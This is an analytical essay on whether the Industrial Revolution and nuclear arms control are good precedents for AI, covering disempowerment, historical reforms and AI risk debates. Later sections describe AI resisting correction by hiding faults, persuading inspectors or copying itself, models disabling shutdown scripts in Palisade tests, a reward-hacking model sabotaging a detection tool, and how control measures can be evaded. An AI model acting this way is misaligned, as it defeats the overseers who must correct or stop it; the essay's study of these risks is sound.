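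Comparative advantage means that some work will be worth giving to people, but it doesn't guarantee that the pay will cover their food. Employers will not usually pay a person more than it costs to have a machine do the same job. If that cost falls to 50 cents an hour, they will usually pay people no more than that, and a strike by workers earning so little would put little pressure on anyone.

People could live on capital instead of wages. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to the humans who own things, though it accepts that only a small fraction of people own much. A public fund like Norway's could give everyone a share, but people would then depend on the state to protect their property or pay them. In the discussion of Kulveit's reply, one commenter points out that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living,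 while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve.

People could also still vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the remedies for many kinds of disempowerment are political, since people will still elect representatives who can regulate AI. Retired people, for example, do well without working in rich democracies, where governments spend heavily on them partly because they vote. But workers have a reason to support that spending because they expect to retire one day. The owners of AI companies would have less reason to support unemployed people, since they do not expect to become unemployed themselves.

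Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the vote is permanent, because it is hard to exclude people from politics once they have formed parties. Much of that difficulty comes from people's ability to resist, which AI might reduce. Votes could also lose their effect without anyone abolishing them. According to *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), AI's need for computing has concentrated capital and given technology companies more reason to try to shape the rules that govern them.

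### Whether people could wait and respond later

If all this happens slowly, people may have time to deal with it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving much of the work until later, when people will understand the problem better and can use powerful AI to help solve it. People may also have more time than Kulveit and colleagues expect. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI, and if progress stalls, people will remain necessary for longer.

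People who wait may understand the problem better but be less able to act. Mohseni argues for making binding agreements early, because later ones will reflect the stronger side's greater power. Like promises made to the nineteenth-century poor, a promise from the owners of AI is worth little if nobody can enforce it later. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* likewise argues for taxing AI use before governments lose their reason to look after citizens. The think tank IPPR, in *Strike while AI is hot*, wants to rebuild workers' power now so that they can claim a share of the gains.

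Governments could also try to keep workers necessary. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) favour AI that makes human skills more valuable, for example by letting a nurse or an electrician take on harder work. This would preserve workers' wages and bargaining power. But firms will choose such tools only while they are more profitable than replacing staff, so as AI improves, governments would probably have to fund or require them.

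## Whether anyone in 1780 could have improved the outcome

Taxing AI early, or making binding agreements about it, is worth the trouble only if the effects last. The Industrial Revolution changed the world enormously, yet it is hard to say what anyone near its start could have done to make it turn out better. Garfinkel, in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk from 2018, uses this to challenge a popular argument for working on AI. The argument has three premises:

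1. What happens to future generations matters most, if people today can affect it.
2. Technology will probably make the distant future very different from the present.
3. AI will probably cause especially large changes.

Garfinkel broadly accepts the argument's premises but denies that they show working on AI is a very good way to influence the long-run future. The wheel, the steam engine and electricity all changed the world, but he finds it very difficult to imagine anything an individual could have done early on that would have had lasting and foreseeably good effects. His example is an Englishman in 1780 who wants industry to go well for people in the twenty-first century.

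A rough formula shows what is missing:

benefit of acting = change in the odds × difference between the outcomes

A technology's importance affects only the second term. If steam power would have arrived and had much the same effects whatever the Englishman did, the first term was close to zero. If he could not tell which outcome was better, he could not know whether his efforts would do good or harm.

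### Three ways AI might offer leverage

Garfinkel considers three reasons why AI might be different, and has doubts about each. One is that AI could cause instability, making war between great powers more likely by changing which countries are strongest or by producing weapons that favour the attacker. Garfinkel thinks this deserves far more research, but in 2018 nobody had done enough to know whether AI would be destabilising at all. He also argues, while admitting that it sounds callous, that even a mid-sized war might make little difference to the distant future.

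Another is lock-in. The American Constitution and the outcome of the Second World War have shaped events for generations, and decisions about AI might last even longer. But apart from the major religions, Garfinkel finds few choices that have lasted for many centuries, and people can rarely tell what would be good to preserve. If English politicians in 1780 could have made their institutions permanent, they would probably have kept slavery legal and denied the vote to most men and all women.

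The last is accidents, in which powerful AI systems do lasting harm that nobody intended. Garfinkel thought the published case for this was thin. Most of it predated modern machine learning and relied on toy examples, such as an AI that turns the world into paperclips because a factory owner told it to make as many as possible. In these examples, a system receives its goal after becoming extremely capable, whereas developers usually train a system towards a goal while it becomes more capable. An online commenter on Garfinkel's talk replied that the order matters little because an accident could happen either way.

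Despite these doubts, Garfinkel ranked work on AI safety and governance "head and shoulders above most areas". He knew of no field that offered much assurance of improving the distant future, but work on AI at least had plausible ways to do so. He also estimated that fewer than a hundred people in the world were working on these problems with the very long run in mind. The field has since grown a great deal, so the shortage of people is now a weaker reason to prioritize it.

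### What "aligning" the Industrial Revolution could have meant

The forecaster Peter Wildeford has asked what it would have meant to "align" the Industrial Revolution of 1760 to 1820, and what someone living in 1720 could have done to help. Steam engines and power looms already did what their owners wanted, so technical alignment has no real counterpart. Aligning the revolution could only have meant structural and political work to change whom it helped and whom it harmed.

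In 1720, steam engines did little except pump water out of mines, so people had little evidence of what they would lead to. An Englishman in 1780 had more, since Watt's engine was in use and cotton mills were opening. He might have taken up the abolition of slavery, the regulation of factories or limits on coal. To help people today, he would have had to see that the change was good and find a way to bring it about, and the change would have had to last.

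### Abolishing slavery

People in 1780 could see that slavery was wrong without predicting the future of industry. The historian Brown says in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that this feeling was already widespread in Britain by the 1780s, but few people acted on it. During the American Revolution, each side blamed the other for slavery, which turned a private discomfort into a political issue. In 1787 campaigners in London founded a society to abolish the slave trade. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery itself, in most of the empire, in 1833.

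Hardly anyone in 1780 would have thought abolition achievable. Wyman-McCarthy writes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (2023) that most Britons who considered the slave trade at all thought it could not be changed. Slavery was not about to collapse by itself either. Research in the 1970s showed that the Atlantic slave economy remained lucrative well into the nineteenth century, although Eric Williams had argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery partly because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable. The historian Seymour Drescher, cited in the New York Review of Books, calls Britain's 1807 decision to abolish the slave trade "econocide".

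The campaigners were right to want slavery ended, but they wrongly expected it to decline steadily once the slave trade had ended, so they needed a second campaign.

The effect has lasted. Slavery is now illegal everywhere, though it continues in secret. Brown thinks that without British power it could have remained legal well into the twentieth century, and that no country abolished it independently of Britain's example or force. This slightly overstates Britain's role, since enslaved people in Haiti ended slavery there themselves in the 1790s. But after 1815 Britain did use diplomacy and its navy to suppress other countries' slave trades. Brown also warns against confident claims about what would have happened otherwise. He thinks that if Thomas Clarkson, whom he considers the movement's most important figure in England, had died of smallpox at six, there might still have been a movement,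 but a different one.

So an Englishman in 1780 could have helped to do lasting and foreseeable good by opposing slavery, an old institution, rather than by steering the new machines. The machines made abolition harder, because the mills' demand for cotton made American plantations more profitable. This gives people choosing what to work on today some reason to look for wrongs that many already recognise, since acting on those takes less foresight than steering a new technology.

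### Regulating factories

At least a few people saw the harm in factory work before the great expansion of factories. In 1784, the Lancashire magistrates asked a Dr Percival and other doctors to investigate conditions in the cotton mills. The doctors' report recommended a longer midday break and an earlier end to the day for everyone who worked there.

Such rules took decades to enforce. Parliament's first factory law, in 1802, covered apprentices, many of them pauper children whom parishes had sent to the mills. According to Innes's *Origins of the Factory Acts*, magistrates in many counties appointed visitors to check on the mills, but the visitors rarely reported anything, and more and more owners failed to register their mills. In 1819 another law set a minimum age of nine and a maximum working day of 12 hours in cotton mills. Parliament did not provide for salaried inspectors until 1833,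 49 years after Percival's report.

Even then, the effect on child labour is uncertain. The economic historian Tuttle is fairly convinced by the argument that the laws did little to deter employers, because fines were small and enforcement was lax. According to factory inspectors' figures, the share of mill workers who were under 13 fell from 13.4% in 1835 to 4.7% in 1838, but had risen again to 10.4% in 1869. The law itself may have caused some of that rise, since an Act of 1844 let children aged eight to twelve work half days if they also went to school.

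Official figures could also miss many children. *Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) matches records from two large cotton firms with the 1851 census and finds that the census understated children's factory employment by a third. It concludes that the early Factory Acts did not reduce this employment immediately or effectively. *Child Labor and the Division of Labor* (Galbi, 1994) finds that children's share of the cotton workforce was already falling before Parliament passed any effective law. The first mills had relied on children because adults new to factory work were not very productive, but as the industry grew, owners could hire experienced adults.

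Workplace inspection has lasted to this day. But higher wages, heavier machinery and compulsory schooling would probably have taken most children out of the mills eventually. If so, a successful campaign in 1784 would have spared many children years of exhausting work without making much difference to people now. It would still have been well worth doing, but it would not have given the campaigners much leverage in Garfinkel's sense.

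### Limiting coal

Nobody in 1780 knew about climate change, which in hindsight seems the obvious reason to have limited coal. People did complain about the smoke. But scientists only began to explain how the atmosphere keeps the Earth warm in the 1820s, and the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius didn't calculate how much extra carbon dioxide would heat the planet until 1896. He thought a warmer climate would be mostly pleasant, so even someone who understood the physics could have misjudged which outcome was better.

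A modest tax on coal was feasible, and Britain taxed coal shipped along its coast until 1831. A tax high enough to hold back steam power would have been less feasible, because Britain was at war with France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815 and coal was one of its main advantages. Such a tax might also have delayed the rise in living standards, since coal had begun to free the economy from its shortage of land.

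The direct benefit of limiting coal burning would have been tiny. All the coal burned between 1760 and 1820 released less carbon dioxide than the world now emits in a month. To make a real difference today, the limit would have had to last two centuries in every country with coal to burn.

### How competition undoes choices

A limit on coal would probably have failed because of military and economic competition. Dafoe, now at Google DeepMind, considers this problem very general. In a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he argues that technology only creates options, and that competition forces people to take them. A society can refuse a useful technology for a time, but if another adopts it and becomes richer or stronger, the first has to follow or risk losing its resources to the second.

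Dafoe's main example is Japan. Its rulers brought the country's gunsmiths together in one place and paid them not to make guns, and for about two hundred years Japan let its firearms fall far behind Europe's. Then in 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon, and promised to return with more ships. After 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, points out that the sea had protected Japan, and that a country on the Asian steppe would have had much less freedom to choose.

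Competitive pressure can be economic as well as military. British towns long had their own small power stations, which suited a tradition of local control, but running so many separate systems eventually became too expensive, and Britain adopted a national grid. In a later podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*, Garfinkel applies similar reasoning to the origins of farming. Even if hunter-gatherers had foreseen that farming would lead to autocratic empires and had somehow kept up a ban on it for 5,000 years, he argues, someone would have started farming once the agreement broke down.

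Abolition is hard to explain on this view. It went against Britain's economic interests, yet competition did not bring slavery back, probably because Britain was the strongest naval power and could make its rivals accept the same restriction. Japan gave up guns on its own, and its choice lasted only until a stronger country took an interest in it. If this explanation is right, limits on AI are more likely to last when the leading countries adopt them and press others to do the same.

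Dafoe thinks people can influence a technology before they make large investments in it, because those investments are hard to undo. American cities that spread out to suit cars, for example, cannot easily become compact again. But he suspects that people often exaggerate this kind of lock-in, and that most technologies won because they were more practical than the alternatives.

Dafoe also sees a choice about which safety work to do. Someone could have invented the seatbelt before the car, and researchers can similarly look for safeguards that AI will need later. But companies already want their products to behave, so they would do much of this work anyway. For example, researchers worried about advanced AI helped develop the now-standard method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, but Dafoe suggests it might have arrived only about two years later without them. He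 therefore recommends working on problems that the market will not solve in time, such as detecting a system that hides its real aims.

A two-year delay would have made no difference to the long-run effects of steam, but it might with AI. If METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI can complete, kept doubling about every 3.6 months, a safeguard delayed by two years could come too late for several generations of dangerous systems.

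Dafoe puts at least as much weight on cooperation between countries. Countries that trusted one another could agree to use AI only where it was safe, even if researchers had only partly solved alignment, while rival powers might use obedient systems against each other even if alignment were completely solved. People may also be able to influence which abilities AI gains first. Dafoe would like it to become good at helping people and states reach agreements before its scientific abilities advance rapidly. Some safety researchers prefer the reverse, because socially unskilled systems would find it harder to outwit people.

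### Why AI might be easier to steer

By the time of his Hear This Idea interview, around 2023, Garfinkel thought people could do more to prevent AI accidents than they could have done about earlier revolutions. (In 2018 he had said that his main concern had moved from accidents to instability.) He stressed that almost everybody wants AI systems to do what their users intend. If researchers found a reliable way to ensure this, developers would adopt it without a treaty, and competition would not undo it. If they failed, and an AI system killed everyone or took control that people could not take back, that outcome would last too. Research done now might affect which of these happens.

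This works best if safety methods do little to make a product slower or less capable, because a company under pressure might skip those that do. Garfinkel thought Microsoft had rushed out a chatbot in the hope of winning the search market, and that Google had then hurried to build its own for fear of losing it. He could not imagine a company releasing a system that it believed had a 50% chance of killing everyone, but he could more easily imagine one dismissing a speculative 0.25% risk. He was also less confident that people could have a lasting effect on the risk of war, because a war avoided in one decade can still break out in a later one.

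Other arguments rely on how companies build and sell AI. One commenter on Garfinkel's 2018 talk notes that a triangular wheel would have failed, whereas many different kinds of AI might work well. An early design could survive without being the best if customers find it hard to switch. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and every copy of a model comes from the same training, so a developer who changes a model can affect millions of users at once. A mill owner who shortened the working day helped the workers in one mill.

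Having few developers is not enough, though. From 1775 to 1800 a single partnership, Boulton and Watt, held the patent on the best steam engine, and it is hard to name anything it could have done with that power to help people today. A developer can spread a good design quickly by copying it, but can replace it just as quickly, so the design will last only if some other obstacle makes it hard to replace.

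The most plausible obstacle is that people might hand over so much responsibility to AI systems that they could not take it back. When an audience member asked about this in 2018, Garfinkel thought it fairly plausible in the very long run but did not expect it soon. He said people could do little about it now if it took a thousand years. AI has since improved quickly enough to make a much earlier handover easier to imagine, but that does not mean the handover would be irreversible.

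### What evidence would show high leverage

Evidence that AI will have huge effects cannot settle this, because it shows only importance. Several other observations would be more useful:

- **Safeguards that survive competition.** A developer keeps a costly safety measure for years after its rivals have dropped theirs, or persuades them to adopt it.
- **Early designs that persist.** Models that began with different training methods go on behaving differently. If they all become alike within a year or two, the early choices probably did not matter much.
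- **Users who cannot switch.** Hospitals, banks or ministries want to replace an AI system and find that they cannot do it at a reasonable cost.
- **Warnings that prove correct.** Researchers describe a problem that companies have no commercial reason to fix, develop a remedy, and later find that the problem appears and the remedy works.

The last of these would be the most persuasive, because foresight is what the Englishman of 1780 most obviously lacked. Training models on people's judgements is only a partial example, since companies also had a commercial reason to want it.

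If such evidence does not appear, it may make sense to leave some problems until more capable AI can help with them. People could also work on AI to help those alive in the next few decades, just as the factory reformers worked to help the children of their own time. That takes much less foresight, and the people doing it would live to see whether it worked.

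## Where the comparison fails if AI systems pursue goals of their own

Early steam boilers sometimes burst and killed the people working beside them. Engineers worked out why and built stronger boilers, and inspectors and insurers pressed owners to use them. An AI system pursuing its own goals might resist this kind of correction in ways a steam engine could not, by hiding its faults during an inspection, persuading the inspector not to shut it down or copying itself to another computer.

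The best reason to doubt that AI belongs with steam, electricity and computers is that AI systems might pursue goals of their own. When an ordinary machine does harm, people can notice, switch it off and change the design. They may take decades, as Parliament did with child labour in the mills, but the machine does nothing to stop them. A system with its own goal could have a reason to interfere, since it can achieve very little once it is switched off.

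In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel says that a system has a goal if its behaviour makes most sense as an attempt to accomplish some task. This doesn't require consciousness or desire, so a chess program has the goal of winning, and even a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room warm. The worrying cases are much narrower. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, says that an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by manipulating them.

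If AI systems can pursue goals of their own on a large scale, technical alignment matters far more than it could have for steam power. A parliament can still do some good by taxing the owners of obedient machines forty years late, but it can't tax or regulate a system that has escaped the people who enforce its laws. In the Hear This Idea interview, Garfinkel notes that neither farming nor industry brought a comparable danger of sudden catastrophe.

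The argument holds only if AI systems acquire goals that differ from what people intended, if they are capable enough to resist correction, and if people fail to notice the problem in time.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky's choice of precedent

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky spent weeks arguing on the blog Overcoming Bias about how suddenly such systems might arrive. Their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. "Foom" was their word for an AI that very rapidly improves itself. They disagreed largely because they chose different reference classes.

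Hanson reasoned from the transitions to farming and industry, which are behind his growth modes. No single farm or mill took over the world in either transition. People copied useful inventions, traded with the inventors and hired away their workers, so the gains spread. Progress also depended on many small improvements, which no one group could have made alone. He expected AI to develop in much the same way, with many firms building many tools and relying on one another's work.

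Yudkowsky thought that the evolution of human intelligence was a closer precedent. Humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor roughly six million years ago, and their brains still have the same basic plan, though the human one is three to four times as large. One improvement in general ability eventually let people both build dams and fly to the Moon, without evolution equipping them separately for each. Yudkowsky added that an AI could improve the program that does its thinking, then use the improved program to find the next improvement. Haggstrom (2013) describes a possible result, in which an AI becomes capable enough to take over the world within weeks or even hours.

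| | Hanson: farming and industry | Yudkowsky: human evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The whole economy accelerates together | One system races ahead of everything else |
| Power | Many firms and countries share it | The first project holds it, or the AI does |
| What to work on | Law, property and trade that let different minds coexist | A way to give an AI safe goals before anyone builds it |

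Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about speed than the table might suggest. Growth as fast as Hanson's model allowed would leave governments almost no time to react. But if thousands of firms shared in that growth, they could keep one another in check, and a mistake by one would not necessarily ruin everyone. Nobody could restrain a single system that pulled ahead, or try again if it went wrong. That is why the debate also covered what Dai and Crowley, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, call "the need for a theory of Friendliness".

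An Econlib post sides with Hanson on how a superintelligence would arrive, if one ever did, and argues that people learn more about the world by observing it than by imagining a mind that keeps making itself smarter. This is a fair objection to the most dramatic part of Yudkowsky's forecast, which rests on causal reasoning alone because no animal has ever redesigned its own brain. Hanson's precedents are limited too. Farming and industry changed what people could do, but people still did the planning, so neither transition can show what happens when something else takes over the planning.

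Events since 2008 have given each of them some support. In Go, according to *The Problem*, AI went within a year from never beating a professional to never losing to one. A later system, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and passed every human player in three days. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can practise against itself as many times as needed.

The most general AI systems learned from a vast amount of human writing. Large companies spent billions of dollars building them, and rivals have stayed fairly close behind, much as Hanson would have predicted. Yet the same basic method produced systems that can write software, discuss law and solve chemistry problems without a separate invention for each, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that AI has begun to help improve AI, but so far this has taken months and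 has happened inside a company with many human employees.

The answer also affects how much the Industrial Revolution can guide people's choice of work. In Garfinkel's discussion *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, one reader suggested that the comparison holds only to the extent that AI's takeoff is slow. If the first very capable system became more powerful than the rest of the world, anyone who had influenced its design would have an enormous effect on the future, whereas nobody in England in 1780 had such an opportunity.

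### Gorillas and people

Yudkowsky's precedent also supports a simpler argument that depends less on the speed of change. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but people decide whether gorillas survive, because people are better at planning, inventing and working together. If AI systems became better than people at all of these and had goals of their own, they might decide what happens to people. They could harm people without hating them, just as people have wiped out many species by clearing land for farms.

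The obvious weakness of the ape analogy is that apes did not design humans. They could not choose what humans would want or test them first. AI developers choose the training data, reward some behaviours over others, and can withdraw a model that goes wrong. Dogs may be a better precedent in this respect, since people bred them for obedience over thousands of years and they seldom turn on their owners, although dogs never became cleverer than people.

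Evolution is also a poor model of training. It rewarded only passing on genes, yet people ended up with many other aims, and some use birth control or die for a cause. Safety researchers take this as a warning that an AI might acquire goals different from the ones its developers rewarded. In the interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel suggests that humans may have turned out this way because their recent ancestors could not understand what a gene was, so they evolved simpler aims instead, such as finding food and having sex. An AI that can understand what its developers want might not need such substitutes, especially if they train it for long enough and in enough different situations.

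That reply weakens the comparison but doesn't remove the worry. A system can understand what people want and still pursue something else, just as people who know about genes still use contraception. Simple rules of thumb may also remain useful to a clever system, because working out the consequences of every action takes too long.

The comparison also exaggerates what intelligence achieves by itself. Humans with brains about the size of ours lived for about two hundred thousand years before anyone farmed, and a person alone in a forest has no great advantage over a gorilla. Human power came largely from language, tools and large groups. AI systems would probably need something similar, and at present they work for rival companies and millions of users. But they can share what they learn much faster than early humans could.

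### Garfinkel's doubts about the classic arguments

Garfinkel began working on AI because of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, which gave the fullest version of the case for catastrophic accidents. By the 2020 interview, he no longer found that case very convincing. The case is roughly that AI remains narrow for years until someone builds a system about as capable as a person, and that this system soon becomes vastly more capable. It would then pursue a harmless-sounding goal, like the one in the paperclip example, so effectively that it would seize everyone's resources and stop people from switching it off.

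Garfinkel doubts the sudden jump at the start. He expects AI systems to take on more kinds of work each year, so the first system that can do everything a person can would already be better than people at most of it. By then, many other powerful systems would exist, and people would have seen smaller failures and had time to work on the causes. Early warning doesn't guarantee success, as climate change shows, but he thinks people are much better off than if the climate had changed overnight.

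He also expands on his 2018 objection that a system's goals and abilities develop together. Suppose developers train a cleaning robot by rewarding it whenever there is less dust in the house. The robot throws away dusty valuables and rips open the sofa to get at the dust inside, so nobody would buy it. To build a robot that people would want, the developers first have to find a way to teach it what people care about, perhaps by having them judge its work, so technical alignment is part of making the product.

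This has held up well. Companies did have to train chatbots on people's judgements before the public found them very useful. But customers can only reward behaviour they can see. Garfinkel himself gives the example of an AI that plans cities. It might behave well enough for officials to trust it while pursuing something slightly different from what they want, and the harm could take years to appear.

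Garfinkel also argues that even if most possible goals would lead a powerful system to do terrible things, it doesn't follow that developers will probably build a system with such goals. If an aeroplane had ten windows that could open, only one of the 1,024 possible arrangements would have every window shut. Aeroplanes still don't fly with their windows open, because engineers don't choose an arrangement at random. This is a good reply to an argument that only counts possibilities. However, a developer has to infer a model's goals from what it does, whereas an engineer can see whether a window is open.

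A system might also pretend to behave well until it was strong enough to stop. Garfinkel replies that researchers should see clumsy deception long before they meet a system that deceives everyone. They had already seen a simulated robot hand that appeared to grip an object without holding it. He adds that children lie a good deal even though adults often catch them.

After all this, Garfinkel put the chance of an existential accident at roughly a tenth of his earlier estimate. He compared the classic argument for this risk to a mathematical proof with gaps, which may still have a true conclusion. He still supported AI safety research, partly because AI systems already misbehave and will become more powerful. But he would not have urged someone with a talent for biology to leave pandemic work for it. In his 2023 talk *Catastrophic Risks from Unsafe AI*, he named misalignment as one of two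 key threats. He recommended concentrating on "tightrope" scenarios, in which careful action makes the difference between safety and disaster.

### Keeping control by ordinary means

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the species comparison altogether. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that keeping control of AI takes no technical breakthroughs, and predict that it will become a growing part of most jobs. They have in mind methods that engineers already use:

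- **Auditing:** developers and outsiders test a system before release and at intervals afterwards.
- **Monitoring:** people watch a system while it works and step in when it behaves unexpectedly.
- **Least privilege:** a program gets access only to what its task requires, so a faulty one can do less damage.

These methods work without anyone knowing a system's goals. Least privilege limits the damage a program can do, whether it is confused, hacked or scheming. Narayanan and Kapoor don't oppose aligning models, but they think defences should mostly lie elsewhere. For example, spam filters and secure browsers do more to protect people from fraudulent emails than a model that refuses to write them.

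Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They think research could likewise show whether the danger from AI is real.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that ordinary controls suit the early stages, when AI is roughly as capable as people, but will fail against much more capable systems. It compares the problem to spying. An intelligence agency needs secure computers, but it also has to make sure its own staff are not working for the enemy, since a clever insider can get round almost any rule. Likewise, it would be safer to build a system whose goals do not lead it to try to defeat its controls than to rely on the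 controls alone.

AI Futures Project also denies that speculative risks are fundamentally different from other risks. Forecasters on the website Metaculus disagree widely about nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not consider speculative. A quarter of them put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter at 40% or more. In early March 2020, many sensible people thought a global pandemic was unlikely because most outbreaks fade. Waiting for better evidence works for an asteroid that astronomers can track for years, but not for a danger that might strike before better evidence is available.

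The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. AI Futures Project accepts that ordinary controls could work indefinitely if AI never became very capable or independent, but it doubts that AI will stay that way or that companies will be careful. In 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler" after an update. The company briefly took it down and then brought it back, and millions of people kept asking it questions. The fact that people could switch Grok off supports Narayanan and Kapoor, but hardly anyone wanted it to stay off for long. Commercial pressure also works against least privilege, because an AI assistant is more useful if it can read its owner's email and spend money.

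### What models have done in tests

Garfinkel expected that any serious problem would show up first in milder forms, and researchers have since found some. In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave thirteen models simple tasks and warned them partway through that the computer was about to shut down. Over more than 100,000 trials, several models disabled the shutdown program so they could finish. Even when explicitly told not to interfere, some models interfered in up to 97% of trials.

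The results differed greatly between models, and small changes in wording had a large effect. The models may have put the task ahead of the instruction without any interest in their own survival, but that would still be a kind of failure that a steam engine could not have. However, the setting was artificial, with little at stake, and none of the models could have stopped the researchers from shutting them down.

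Anthropic's 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, looked at how unintended aims might arise. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those tricks earned a reward. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. When they asked it to help build a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

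This is some evidence for the part of the evolution comparison that Garfinkel found hard to assess, since training the model for one thing also produced something else. But the researchers had deliberately taught the model how to cheat, and they found a simple remedy, which was to tell it during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The researchers found the problem and corrected it, as people would with an ordinary technology.

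Models pursue high scores outside such experiments too, as they did in Epoch AI's test of AI research. Models are also becoming harder to oversee as they improve, partly because they can often recognize tests.

None of this shows that models pursue one unintended goal consistently. *The Hot Mess of AI*, a January 2026 paper by researchers working with Anthropic, tested that directly by giving models the same tasks many times and splitting their errors into two parts. A clock that is always ten minutes slow has a consistent error, which statisticians call bias. A clock that shows a different wrong time whenever anyone looks at it has variance. The researchers measured:

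incoherence = error from variance ÷ total error

A model that steadily pursued the wrong goal would score close to 0 for incoherence, and one that failed at random would score close to 1. The longer the models reasoned and acted, the more incoherent their failures became, and in several experiments larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. The researchers therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than consistent pursuit of the wrong goal.

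If they are right, burst boilers are a better precedent than gorillas, and inspection, backup systems and limits on access would prevent much of the harm. Technical alignment would still be needed, but more of it would go into making systems reliable and removing rewards for cheating. But the result comes from models that newer ones have overtaken, and developers are working hard to make AI agents more consistent over long tasks because customers will pay for that. This consistency could also let an agent pursue a wrong goal for a month.

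## What the comparison with nuclear weapons adds

The danger of nuclear weapons comes less from the warheads themselves than from distrust between the governments that own them. People who compare advanced AI with nuclear weapons mostly fear that rival states will rush to build something catastrophic because each expects the other to build it first. Obedient AI systems and fair domestic taxes would not remove that danger.

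The comparison with nuclear weapons may now be the most popular one in American AI policy. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks it has displaced electricity, the Industrial Revolution and dozens of other comparisons. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme for advanced AI modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and in February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Other people look to the arms control that came later and want a treaty or an international inspectorate for AI. Since the same history is used to support both racing to build AI and limiting it, the comparison cannot settle whether to speed up or slow down.

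The case for a treaty holds only if advanced AI is dangerous enough that rivals would rather limit it than win with it, the competitors are states, and building it requires something scarce that outsiders can count. Advanced chips would be that scarce input, as enriched uranium and plutonium are for bombs, because developers need huge numbers of them and only a few companies can make them. If all these conditions are met, the most useful people may be diplomats, inspectors and engineers who can work out how to check a rival's data centres. This is political work, but it requires different skills from designing welfare payments.

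The scarce input, chips, is the weakest part of the case. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. People can also copy a finished model, which they can't do with a bomb. Limiting chips could slow the training of new models, but it would do much less to stop the spread of a model already stolen or published. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that export controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods.

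### The attempt to control the bomb

Some scientists wanted international control of nuclear weapons before anyone had tested one. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating. The idea of international control gained wide support after the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a rare moment when influential people in the only country with the weapon seriously considered giving it up.

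In January 1946 the American secretary of state set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee turned to a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, and within ten weeks they produced the plan known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

The consultants did not think inspection would be enough, so they proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every activity with a military use. A country caught running its own mine would be in breach whatever it said the uranium was for, so nobody would have to guess its intentions. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no one country would be far ahead if the system collapsed. Countries could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel that was supposed to be useless for bombs, though fuel can't actually be denatured in that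 way.

President Truman then asked the financier Bernard Baruch to negotiate. Baruch changed the plan a good deal before presenting it to the United Nations in June 1946. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a very different plan.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The international authority owns them | Private firms run them | No international control |
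| What happens first | The authority starts work, then the United States hands over its bombs in stages | The Soviet Union discloses its resources | Countries destroy all atomic weapons within three months |
| Punishment | No specific penalties | Swift punishment, with no veto | Each country's own law, and the veto stays |

The two sides disagreed most seriously about who should take the first risk, and each proposed a plan that protected itself if the other cheated. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to reveal military secrets while the United States kept its bombs, and the Americans could then have walked away. The United States would have had to give up all its bombs under Gromyko's plan before anyone could be sure what the Soviet Union was doing.

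Baruch spent much of his effort trying to remove the great powers' veto over sanctions. Zaidi and Dafoe think removing it was probably worthless, since the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war. In December 1946 ten countries voted for his plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and the superpowers' combined stock of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

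Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. A cleverer plan would probably have failed too, because the two governments distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. By mid-1946 the Americans had given up hope and were negotiating for propaganda, and the Soviets were doing much the same.

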